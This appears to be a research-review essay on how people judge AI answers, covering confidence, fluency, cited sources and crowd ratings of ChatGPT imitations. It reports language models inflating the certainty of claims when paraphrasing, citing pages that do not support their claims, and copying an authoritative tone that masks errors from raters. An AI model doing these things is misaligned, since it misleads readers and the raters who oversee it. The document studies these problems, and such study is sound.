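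In these experiments, following the confident partner worked because confidence reflected better evidence. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, separated the two by showing college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the adviser's stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early announcement of the research, describes forecasts for 24 stocks in which both advisers were right equally often. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

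The third experiment found that confidence also affected how many forecasts the students thought each adviser had got right. They thought the overconfident adviser had made fewer mistakes, so they were not just forgiving the mistakes. The same would happen if raters overlooked errors in assertive answers.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether this advantage survives when people see who was right. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs, received an adviser's estimate, and could revise their guess. Confident advisers said they were about 95% sure on average, and unconfident ones about 30%. Participants later rated how competent, reliable and trustworthy their adviser was. The first two rows below come from an experiment with 184 people, and the last from one with 377, in which some participants never learned how accurate the advice was.

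| What participants knew | Rating of confident adviser | Rating of unconfident adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The adviser had been right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| The adviser had been wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Nothing about accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence backfired when participants saw that the adviser had been wrong. When they had no such information, they preferred the confident adviser and moved, on average, 93% of the way from their own estimate to the adviser's, compared with 60% for the unconfident adviser. Whether the advice was correct made no difference. Most people who rate long answers similarly aren't told afterwards which claims were false.

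In a third condition, participants could give up one lottery ticket before each photograph, out of the two at most that they could earn on it, to check how accurate the next piece of advice was. Among those with an unconfident adviser, 53% checked at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence therefore made people less likely to check advice as well as more likely to believe it. Those who never checked moved 83% of the way towards confident advice and 42% towards unconfident advice, while those who did check moved about two thirds of the way towards either. But participants chose whether to check, so those who did may have been less easily impressed to begin with.

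*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation seems highly certain. Advisers who make several predictions can also seem more expert if they are less confident on average but vary their confidence more. A long answer could likewise seem more expert if it is firm about some claims and tentative about others.

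### Checking costs and first impressions

Checking facts also took effort for the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study. The instructions for marking errors told these crowdworkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Each pair of texts paid £0.60, and Hosking and colleagues report median pay of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the prompt, which could include a whole news article, read both texts, and look for each type of error in both. Krishna and colleagues' freelancers needed 41 seconds per clause, and at that rate the crowdworkers can't have checked many claims.

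If raters judge what is easy to judge, the errors that are easiest to see should affect overall scores the most. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, which covered 900 texts, refusing to answer lowered the overall score more than any other error, and much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the prompt. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a refusal gives the reader nothing and may deserve a larger penalty than a single false statement.

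A first impression can influence the scores for qualities that raters haven't checked. The best evidence comes from Hosking and colleagues' attention check, which included texts written for a different prompt. Raters scored these mismatched texts below the matching ones more than 97% of the time. They marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, but did not mark them down for repetition or for refusing to answer. A halo effect alone should have affected those scores too. Raters seem to have judged accurately where errors were easy to see, and relied on their general impression where checking took more work.

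Another possible explanation is that some raters, despite their instructions, marked a summary of the wrong news article as factually wrong because it misdescribed the right one. They may also have understood "contradicts itself" as contradicting the prompt. The ratings of the mismatched texts therefore suggest a halo effect but do not prove it.

An experiment on translation supports the idea that people reward accuracy when they can judge it easily. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people AI translations beside the original texts. Some translations were easy to read but left out or changed more of the source, while the researchers had revised others to follow it more closely. Participants rated the more faithful versions higher for simple stories, but rated the two versions about equally for complex literary and philosophical prose.

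The more readable versions did not win for either kind of text. If readability were the main cue, they should have won, especially when the original was difficult. People seem to have lost the ability to recognise faithfulness without starting to prefer readability. However, Mao and colleagues did not measure the two mechanisms separately, and a preference for readability may have cancelled out some remaining preference for faithfulness in the complex texts.

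### Assertive and cautious texts compared

Hosking and colleagues' second experiment tests several of these explanations on model outputs. Besides the hidden instructions to write assertively or cautiously, they used one that asked for short words, as if talking to a child, and another that asked for technical terms and complex language. They collected 1,500 texts from five language models, about 300 for each of the four instructions and 300 without any. These are the shares of texts in which the crowdworkers, and the researchers in their own check of a subset, found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

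| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found factual errors in about twice as many assertive texts as cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked errors in less than a third as many assertive texts as cautious ones. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers' ratings would have concluded that an assertive tone made the models more accurate.

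The researchers' percentages come from small numbers, probably 6 of 48 cautious texts and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they describe their own marks as not strictly unbiased. But the crowdworkers' marks would be evidence of bias even if the true error rates were equal, because the crowdworkers didn't mark the two kinds of text about equally.

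Individual crowdworkers were less careless than the figures suggest. In the first experiment, four people rated each text, and the researchers counted an error only if most of them marked it, or half an error if they split two–two. The second experiment had a similar design. If each crowdworker independently noticed the errors in 30% of the faulty texts, this method would record only about 22% of those texts as faulty, which is close to the ratio of the two percentages for texts written without an instruction (4.3 to 20.3). By the same calculation, each crowdworker would have noticed the errors in about 55% of the faulty cautious texts and 18% of the faulty assertive ones. These rough estimates assume that crowdworkers never marked an error where there was none. If a cautious tone also made them suspicious of correct texts, the true figure for cautious texts would be lower than 55%.

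Crowdworkers missed most of the errors even in texts written without an instruction about tone. An assertive tone made them miss more, but it can't be why they missed most errors in the first place. The effort of checking is a better explanation.

The rates at which crowdworkers marked factual errors in the simple and complex texts did not differ significantly. If people take ease of reading as a sign of truth, they should have marked fewer errors in the simple texts. Overall quality ratings also rose with perceived complexity, with a correlation of 0.53. People may have taken technical language as a sign of expertise, or the complex texts may have been better, since the researchers found fewer factual errors in them. These results count against the idea that short words and simple sentences make a text more believable. They don't show the effect of clumsy prose, because all the models wrote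 fluently.

Missed repetition is harder to explain by the effort of checking, because a rater can see repetition without looking anything up. The researchers found it in 10.5% of the assertive texts and 15.2% of the complex ones, but the crowdworkers marked it in only 1.2% and 3.2%. For texts written without an instruction, the gap was much smaller, with 5.1% marked by the researchers and 3.2% by the crowdworkers. The impressive style may have created a halo effect that hid even this fault. But the numbers are again small, since the researchers found repetition in only about six assertive texts and nine complex ones.

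The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality is weaker evidence than the error marks, because the assertiveness raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and an explanation's quality is part of what makes it persuasive. These raters were a separate group of crowdworkers, though, so one person's general impression could not have raised both scores.

The hidden instructions sometimes changed the content of an answer as well as its tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model without special instructions gave a recipe. With the cautious instruction, which told it to act as if unfamiliar with the topic, the same model said it knew little about sloe gin and offered to explain ordinary gin instead. A reader who wanted sloe gin would rightly give that answer a low score. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Excluding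 refusals makes the comparison fairer, but the remaining cautious texts are then only those in which the model was willing to answer.

The tasks also differed from ordinary long-form question answering. Only the how-to guides answered questions. The other tasks were summarizing news articles and describing products on Amazon. Product descriptions are supposed to persuade, so it is reasonable to prefer an assertive one. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may express caution while still answering the question.

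### False health advice and an invented dynasty

In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a conversational manner made a chatbot's false information more credible. According to McVerry, 477 people thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each chose a question from a list and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

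Liao and Sundar explain their result by arguing that a conversational manner weakens people's belief that machines lack human intuition. This differs somewhat from mistaking fluency for truth or confidence for knowledge, although friendly, tailored replies may also be easier to read and sound more confident. Because the chatbot always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether people became worse at distinguishing true from false advice or trusted all advice more.

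The researchers also gave some participants ways to check the information. A small warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the information. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so, which supports the idea that people check more when it is easy but also shows that many won't check even when it takes only a click. Those who chose to click may already have been more sceptical.

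In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can recognise a fluent falsehood without help. They prepared true and false passages about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. The false ones matched the true ones in length and tone but contained inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China and a molecule called "Theanine-B". The 81 participants, who had no expertise in these subjects, each read one passage per topic and rated it from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Of each participant's three passages, one had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified.

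Without a label, the false passages averaged 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people treated fluency as if it were truth. But without a label, the only true passage was about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha. With the "Made with AI" banner it was the other way round. Arranging the same averages by topic gives a different picture:

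| Topic | False passage | True passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silk and matcha | 6.28 (no label) | 6.70 (AI banner) |
| Quantum computing | 5.04 (AI banner) | 5.78 (no label) |

True passages scored higher in both rows. People seem to have found quantum computing less believable in general, which would have hidden some ability to tell true passages from false ones. The banner may also have affected the scores, so the table doesn't prove that people could tell them apart. Even if the topic had made no difference, the sample would be too small to rule out that they could. With about 27 ratings of the unlabelled true passage and 54 of the unlabelled false ones, the true passages could plausibly have had an advantage of up to half a point.

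The more secure finding is that the unlabelled false passages averaged above the middle of the scale. Some participants gave the writing as a reason for their ratings. One called the passages "believable and well written", and another judged them by how the text "was worded and flowed". However, every passage was fluent, so the experiment can't show that clumsily written false passages would have been rated lower. The Radboud University study is better evidence that style itself affects ratings, because an eloquent chatbot with wrong answers scored as well as a curt one with right answers.

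With the verification panel, true passages averaged 8.08 and false ones 3.93. The researchers had set the panel by hand so that it was always right, and participants mostly believed it. This shows how readily people use evidence that takes them no effort to get, but a panel with mistakes might have misled them just as easily.

### When are these cues reasonable?

Nobody can check everything, so it makes sense to use fluency and confidence if they usually accompany the truth. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, treat this as a question about reliability: the cue is justified if relying on it generally leads to true beliefs. They analyse it with Bayes' theorem, which for polished writing gives

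$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{polished})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{polished})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{false})}$$

The last fraction measures how useful the cue is. Suppose 80% of answers are true, and that 90% of the true answers but only 30% of the false ones are polished. The odds that an answer is true start at 4 to 1, and polish triples them to 12 to 1, a 92% chance. An answer without polish has only a 36% chance of being true, so a rater would be right to rely on polish here. Now suppose a language model writes every answer, and 95% of both the true and the false answers are polished. The last fraction becomes 1, and a polished answer has an 80% chance of being true, the same as any other answer. A rater who still gives polish its old weight will overestimate that chance as 92%.

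Zhang and colleagues explain why trusting fluent writing used to make sense. Writing articulate prose took education and editing, so people who could do it were more likely to be competent in other ways. Economists and biologists call this kind of sign a *costly signal*, which is reliable only as long as it is hard to fake. Language models can now produce polished text on any subject with little human effort, so the quality of the prose no longer depends on how much work went into the facts.

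Confidence is different because a language model could in principle sound confident only when it had good grounds. But in Steyvers and colleagues' data, the models' own probabilities indicated something about their reliability that their ordinary wording did not convey.

Rewriting can also make a text sound more confident without adding any knowledge. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to paraphrase or rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model judged whether each new version expressed more or less certainty than the original. Its judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual's did, though people often disagreed about certainty. When models paraphrased scientific findings, the degree of certainty changed in between 37.5% and 64% of the sentences. When they rewrote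 the findings as news, it changed in about 75% for two of the models.

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase a claim's certainty as to decrease it, whereas random changes would do both equally often. One model paraphrased a radiologist's suggestion that a lung disease might explain an unusual space behind the breastbone as a statement that it did. Human writers exaggerate too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which the media made about 30% of scientific findings sound stronger. They tested some small and older models, so the rates may be different for the strongest current systems.

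Repeated paraphrasing can increase the distortion. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, paraphrased the medical sentences once, it made 20% of them more certain. Although nobody had looked at the X-rays again, 40% were more certain than the originals after five rounds.

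## Do readers check the sources an answer cites?

A citation should make an answer easier to check. Someone who doesn't know whether blood thinners dissolve clots can follow a link and read what a medical site says. But this only works if the source supports the claim and the reader opens it. If nobody opens it, the citation is a surface feature, like a heading or a confident tone. It may still help readers judge the answer, provided that systems seldom cite pages that don't support their claims.

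### How many citations hold up

Chatbots that search the web now cite something most of the time. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers told the models to name their sources, and 85% to 98% of answers had at least one link, depending on the model. How often a model cited sources did not predict how accurate it was. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cited no source for 327 of the 3,481 medical questions in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The summaries were less likely to cite anything for longer, more complex and riskier questions.

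Few citations are entirely made up. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) puts the share at 1% to 2%. More often, the cited page is real but doesn't support the answer's claim.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 Stack Exchange questions to ten models from five companies, downloaded the cited pages, and had a language model compare each citing sentence with its source. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% misrepresented the source. The share ranged from 12.3% for the best model to 44.9% for the worst. Most citations were either fully supported by the page or had no basis in it, with few in between.

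The language model's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (kappa between 0.79 and 0.88 across all its labelling tasks). But the researchers could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages, so the rate for the rest is unknown. A claim missing from the cited page may also be true, so the 30.6% measures how often a reader who follows a link will fail to find support, not how often the answer is wrong.

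Seo and colleagues also judged whether each type of source suited the subject, since a page can support a claim and still be unreliable. A personal blog might be suitable for cooking but not for medicine. They found 27.1% of the citations unsuitable. The models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 mostly chose suitable sources (8% were unsuitable) but misrepresented 42.3% of them, while Claude Haiku misrepresented the fewest but chose unsuitable ones 30.1% of the time. A rater who glances at GPT-5's links will see respectable institutions and has to read the pages to find the misrepresentations.

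A quick spot check often misses citations that don't support their claims. If three of an answer's ten citations fail to do so, a reader who opens one at random has a 30% chance of finding one of them. Opening three raises the chance of finding at least one to 71%.

### How often people open them

Readers rarely open the sources an answer cites. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to pages that had one.

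The true figure may be somewhat higher. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three sources, and they collected the result pages again in April, when some overviews may have cited different sources from the ones people saw. On a phone, the sources may not appear until the user taps a button. People could also check an overview against the ordinary search results, which they clicked on in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. Some questions, such as when a shop closes, also give people little reason to check a source. But even if the researchers missed nine out of ten clicks, people would have opened a cited source in only a tenth of their visits.

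People seem to check sources rarely even when they are asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates used nine chatbots and judged whether the answers were accurate. The instructions didn't mention the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the systems. The sample is too small for the exact rates to mean much, but the students rarely checked the references even though they had a reason to that ordinary users lack.

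### What unopened citations do for trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust by themselves. They recruited 303 people online, and each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. The answers came from GPT-4, cut to three sentences at most. Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer, or five per answer. For some of those who saw citations, the links came from a web search on the answer. For the rest, the researchers picked links at random from those for earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number in brackets, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address.

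On a scale from 1 to 10, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having a citation raised trust, but the difference between one and five was not significant.

Ding and colleagues say that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their numbers support this only weakly. In their regression, citations added 0.39 points to trust, but random ones lost 0.27 of that, which leaves an advantage of 0.13 over no citations. They don't report a test of this advantage across all answers. A rough calculation from the spread of the ratings gives it a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, which is too narrow because the calculation treats each person's ten ratings as independent. Random citations may have raised trust a little or not at all.

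It is also odd that random citations scored 0.27 lower than relevant ones. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (about 10%), and in the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same. The random-citation answers that people checked averaged 7.55, too close to the other averages for so few answers to explain the gap. Some of it may come from chance differences between the people in the two groups.

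*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence that bad references can raise trust as much as good ones. Li and Aral ran an experiment with 4,927 people, representative of American adults, using text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each response was. Adding references increased their trust and their willingness to share the response. The increase was the same for valid references as for broken, invalid or invented ones.

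The references didn't change the text, so they couldn't have made it more informative. Like polished prose, references are no longer a useful sign of accuracy if a system can invent them and readers trust it just as much.

### Does checking lower trust?

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. They may have lost trust in the answers after seeing how poor the sources were, since many participants were given random citations, which could be unrelated to the answer.

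But the researchers didn't decide who checked, so the correlation doesn't show that checking lowers trust. Ding and colleagues prefer the opposite explanation, that people check because they already distrust an answer. Something else could also cause both. A surprising answer may get a low rating and also make people curious about its source, and some people may be sceptical and thorough by temperament.

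People who had looked at a random citation did not rate the chatbot's next answers significantly lower, which is slight evidence against the idea that checking destroys trust. They may still have marked down the answer they checked. Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search more also clicked more, but spent less time evaluating the results. People often click to read more about a subject, so a click doesn't necessarily mean they doubt the answer.

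Distrust may lead people to look for evidence, so researchers who want to measure the effect of checking have to decide who sees it. *PaperTrail* (2026) comes close to doing this. Its 26 participants used a language model for scholarly questions, once with an ordinary interface and once with one that set out the evidence claim by claim. They trusted the model less when they saw the evidence, by 0.44 standard deviations, so seeing evidence can reduce trust. However, they did not rely on the model significantly less, and the researchers suggest that some had too little time to edit what it gave them.

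### How the public and researchers voted

Search Arena and SciArena, two platforms where people compare answers, have measured how citations relate to votes, using the same kind of regression that estimates the effect of length. The votes show which answer people prefer, not how much they trust a single answer. Anyone could ask a question and vote on Search Arena, while SciArena's votes came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training.

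| Length-style coefficient for | Search Arena | SciArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (with contradicting ones) |
| Contradicting citations | Not significant | Counted with irrelevant ones |

If both platforms scaled their features in the usual way, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would beat an equally good rival 55% of the time on Search Arena and 51% on SciArena.

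The third row shows a more striking contrast, in how raters treated irrelevant citations. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split the answers from about 800 conversations into claims and check each cited page. They found that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones. *SciArena* labelled the citations from 3,000 votes in a similar way and found that researchers favoured answers with supporting citations and voted against those with irrelevant or contradicting ones.

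Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway voters. But voters may have been rewarding extra content, since an answer that makes more claims will tend to have more citations of both kinds. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were also near misses that a voter could find useful, where the source covered a related subject or the answer's inference went slightly beyond it. The lack of a significant effect for contradicting citations doesn't show that voters tolerate them, because an effect may have been too uncertain to detect.

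Voters were more likely to prefer answers that cited technical sites such as Stack Overflow, community blogs or social media, and less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia. The questions may help explain this. In one case, a user asked about sports news, and an answer citing a news outlet's sports pages beat one citing Wikipedia, which was less up to date. Voters may have preferred the fresher answer without looking at the source.

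### Fewer citations, but more varied ones

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, went back to the researchers' votes and separated how often an answer cites from how many different sources it uses. They analysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons in which both answers had citations and one clearly won. They measured variety by entropy:

$$\sum_{s} q_s \log_2 \frac{1}{q_s}$$

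The sum runs over every source $s$ that the answer cites, and $q_s$ is that source's share of the answer's citations. An answer with eight citations has a variety of 0 if all eight are to the same review, 2 if two are to each of four papers, and 3 if each is to a different paper.

The regression also included the age of the sources, the length of the answers and how much of each answer's content was missing from the other. It controlled for differences between models, subjects and types of question. One standard deviation more variety than the rival raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, though this gain is barely significant (margin of error 0.1 to 3.5 points). One standard deviation more citations lowered it by 3.5 points, which is a firmer result (1.8 to 5.3 points).

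This doesn't necessarily contradict the small positive coefficient for citation count in *SciArena*, because the two regressions measure different things. Hou and colleagues compare answers with equal variety. An answer that cites four papers once each has a variety of 2, and so does an answer that cites the same four papers twice each, which has twice as many citations but no new sources. Researchers therefore seem to dislike repeated citations, which make a text harder to read and add no evidence. An answer that cites an additional paper gains variety as well as another citation, so the 3.5 points don't mean that researchers penalise every extra source.

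Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a much smaller set, 169 comparisons from *ResearchQA* judged by people who had PhDs or were studying for them. Variety added 11.7 points and extra citations subtracted 6.5, though that second effect could be close to zero. Answers also lost 10.1 points for each standard deviation of mismatches between the citations in the text and the list of references at the end. A rater can see such a mismatch without opening any sources, and has good reason to be suspicious of it, because the model may have invented a reference.

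Neither dataset shows that the raters read the sources. The raters had access to the sources, but Hou and colleagues did not measure whether anyone used that access or whether the sources supported the claims.

### Why did researchers and the public vote differently?

Statistical controls explain part of the difference. Miroyan and colleagues say they counted cited sources, so their measure may be closer to Hou and colleagues' measure of variety than to Hou and colleagues' citation count. If so, raters in both studies liked answers that drew on more sources, and the +0.209 and the −3.5 points don't conflict. But this doesn't explain why irrelevant citations helped on one platform and hurt on the other.

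The two platforms also differ in how models got their sources. On SciArena, both models in a comparison worked from the same 30 passages, so a higher citation count didn't reflect better searching. On Search Arena, each model did its own searching. One model won 63.9% of its comparisons when it read more of the web and 57.6% when it read less, and models that read more also cited more. The regression adjusts for each model's overall strength, but a model may still find more good material for some questions than for others, and its answers to those questions would be better as well as having more citations.

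Access to the sources is a weaker explanation, since Search Arena's voters could also open the web pages its answers cited. The effort needed to check a source differed more. A visitor to a public website doesn't have to read a page before voting, and would probably need to open it to know what it says. SciArena's answers named papers by author and year, so a researcher in the field might recognise a paper and know, without opening it, that it doesn't show what the answer claims.

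Users of Search Arena and SciArena asked different kinds of questions, which gave them different reasons to care about citations. Search Arena's users asked for recommendations, analysis and creative writing as well as facts, and simple fact-finding made up only 19% of their prompts. Someone looking for a restaurant can be happy with an answer even if one of its links is irrelevant. SciArena's users asked about the state of research and wanted the papers as part of the answer. A scientist who plans to cite a paper needs to know that it supports the claim.

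Expertise is probably part of the explanation, because it makes a wrong citation easier to notice. Li and Aral's finding that references increased trust more among people with less education is consistent with this. Careless voting by the public can't be the full explanation, because random votes would pull the coefficients towards zero but wouldn't turn a dislike of irrelevant citations into a preference for them. *SciArena* also merged its labels for irrelevant and contradicting citations, which leaves some doubt about whether researchers disliked the irrelevant ones. The merged coefficient could still be negative if they penalized only the contradictions.

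To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to give experts and the public the same answers and swap some of the citations for irrelevant ones. Hou and colleagues did something similar with four language models as judges, using the *ResearchQA* pairs. They altered one answer's reference list but not its text. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the years lowered the rate at which the judges chose that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. Shuffling the links, so that titles no longer matched their web addresses, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could not open the links, and most human readers don't open them either.

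## Why did crowd ratings overestimate open models that imitated ChatGPT?

In early 2023, several research groups built chatbots that answered much like ChatGPT and cost a few hundred dollars to train. They started from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta had released to researchers. LLaMA could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. Further training on answers from OpenAI's models largely fixed this. Crowdworkers rated such imitations about as good as ChatGPT, but the imitations did much worse on tests of knowledge.

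### Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca by training the version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 52,000 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model related to ChatGPT. Five students on the team compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won by 90 to 89. But the team warned that Alpaca seemed to make things up even more than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave the wrong capital for Tanzania. These findings can both be right, because many of the test prompts asked for things like emails and social media posts, which need few facts.

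Vicuna was trained on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), reported that the 13-billion-parameter model had more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but a note described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 wrote the 80 questions and scored each model's answers out of 10, with no human raters. Vicuna's total of 638 points was 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

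A ratio of such scores is a poor measure of how much of ChatGPT's ability Vicuna had. In a separate comparison, plain LLaMA scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694, so by the same arithmetic it had 74% of Vicuna's quality, even though it had not been trained to hold a conversation. GPT-4 rated ChatGPT's answer above Vicuna's on 55% of the questions.

Koala was a similar model from the University of California, Berkeley. Its seven authors and one colleague later wrote the best-known critique of the approach.

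### High ratings, low scores

In that critique, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT, mostly from ShareGPT. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three workers judged each pair. By majority vote, they rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

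The 70% includes ties. The crowdworkers could pick either answer or call them equal, so someone clicking at random would have rated the imitation equal or better two thirds of the time. But the crowdworkers can't all have clicked at random, because they rated larger imitation models more highly than smaller ones.

Gudibande and colleagues then gave the models questions with known answers. On Natural Questions, which asks short factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA got 20% right before imitation training and 15% after it. ChatGPT got 31%. Imitation didn't improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, or on a set of programming problems either. More imitation data made little difference or lowered the scores, whereas using a larger *base model* (the model before imitation training) raised them substantially.

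The crowdworkers' ratings followed a similar pattern, levelling off with more data and rising with a larger base model. The crowdworkers could therefore tell better imitations from worse ones, but they seem to have underestimated how far all the imitations fell short of ChatGPT.

Gudibande and colleagues think style explains this. They compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's, and used a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt to show how similar two answers from ChatGPT itself would be:

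| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Plain LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 (not a comparison) | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

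The models learned ChatGPT's authoritative tone within the first 20 million tokens of training, and people tend to take that tone as a sign of knowledge. Chatbot Arena's later style control does not adjust for tone.

One prompt was a question about how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Rewards depend partly on luck, so this learning is noisy. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, so that the program can learn from whether an action did better than expected. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. Like ChatGPT's answer, the imitation model's answer had an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary. But according to its list, REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action", when the standard method has no critic.

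Gudibande and colleagues call this answer completely inaccurate. That is only slightly too harsh, since the opening sentence correctly describes actor-critic methods as combining a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with estimates of value. A careful reader could have suspected a problem without knowing the field, because the answer first equates the actor with the policy, then describes the algorithm as learning "the policy and actor simultaneously", as if they were two things.

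Gudibande and colleagues gave the crowdworkers no programming prompts because they thought the workers couldn't judge code reliably. Programming made up 16% of a sample of 50 ShareGPT requests. If it had made up the same share of the test and the imitation model had lost every programming comparison, the 70% would have fallen to 59%.

### Was GPT-4 a better judge?

GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT slightly more than the crowdworkers did, but its ratings, like theirs, stayed flat with more imitation data and rose with a larger base model. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that language models share some human biases. The matching trends are weak evidence of this, because the benchmark scores followed roughly the same pattern.

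A later paper by Vicuna's developers, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), has more direct evidence. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of ShareGPT data, and GPT-4 scored its answers to 80 two-part questions:

| Training data | GPT-4's score out of 10 | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (plain LLaMA) | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| 4.8M tokens (3,000 conversations) | 5.95 | 37.3 |
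| 184M tokens | 6.04 | 44.1 |
| 370M tokens | 6.00 | 47.1 |

Training on 3,000 selected conversations produced nearly all of the improvement in the score GPT-4 gave. Adding the remaining data raised the MMLU score by about ten points but barely changed GPT-4's score. Either GPT-4's grading missed the difference in knowledge or the 80 questions didn't reveal it.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 12 different datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with text-davinci-003's, and how often it preferred a model's answers had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in them. Training on worked solutions raised the score on school mathematics from 14.5 to 40.0, more than any other single dataset did, but GPT-4 preferred that model's answers only 6% of the time. Training on ShareGPT raised the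 mathematics score to only 27.0, but that model won 70.5% of its comparisons. The model trained on worked solutions may have been too terse to be useful in conversation, so GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong to reject its answers, but its preferences were a poor guide to which model was better at mathematics.

### How much of the improvement was real?

Following instructions is a real ability that plain LLaMA lacked. Someone who asks for a polite email is better off with a model that writes one, even if that model knows no more than LLaMA. In the ShareGPT sample, 31% of requests were for generating text and 16% were general questions. If the 255 test prompts were similar, the imitations may really have been nearly as good as ChatGPT on many of them. The ratings and benchmark scores also come from different prompts, so the gap between them is only indirect evidence that the crowdworkers missed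 errors.

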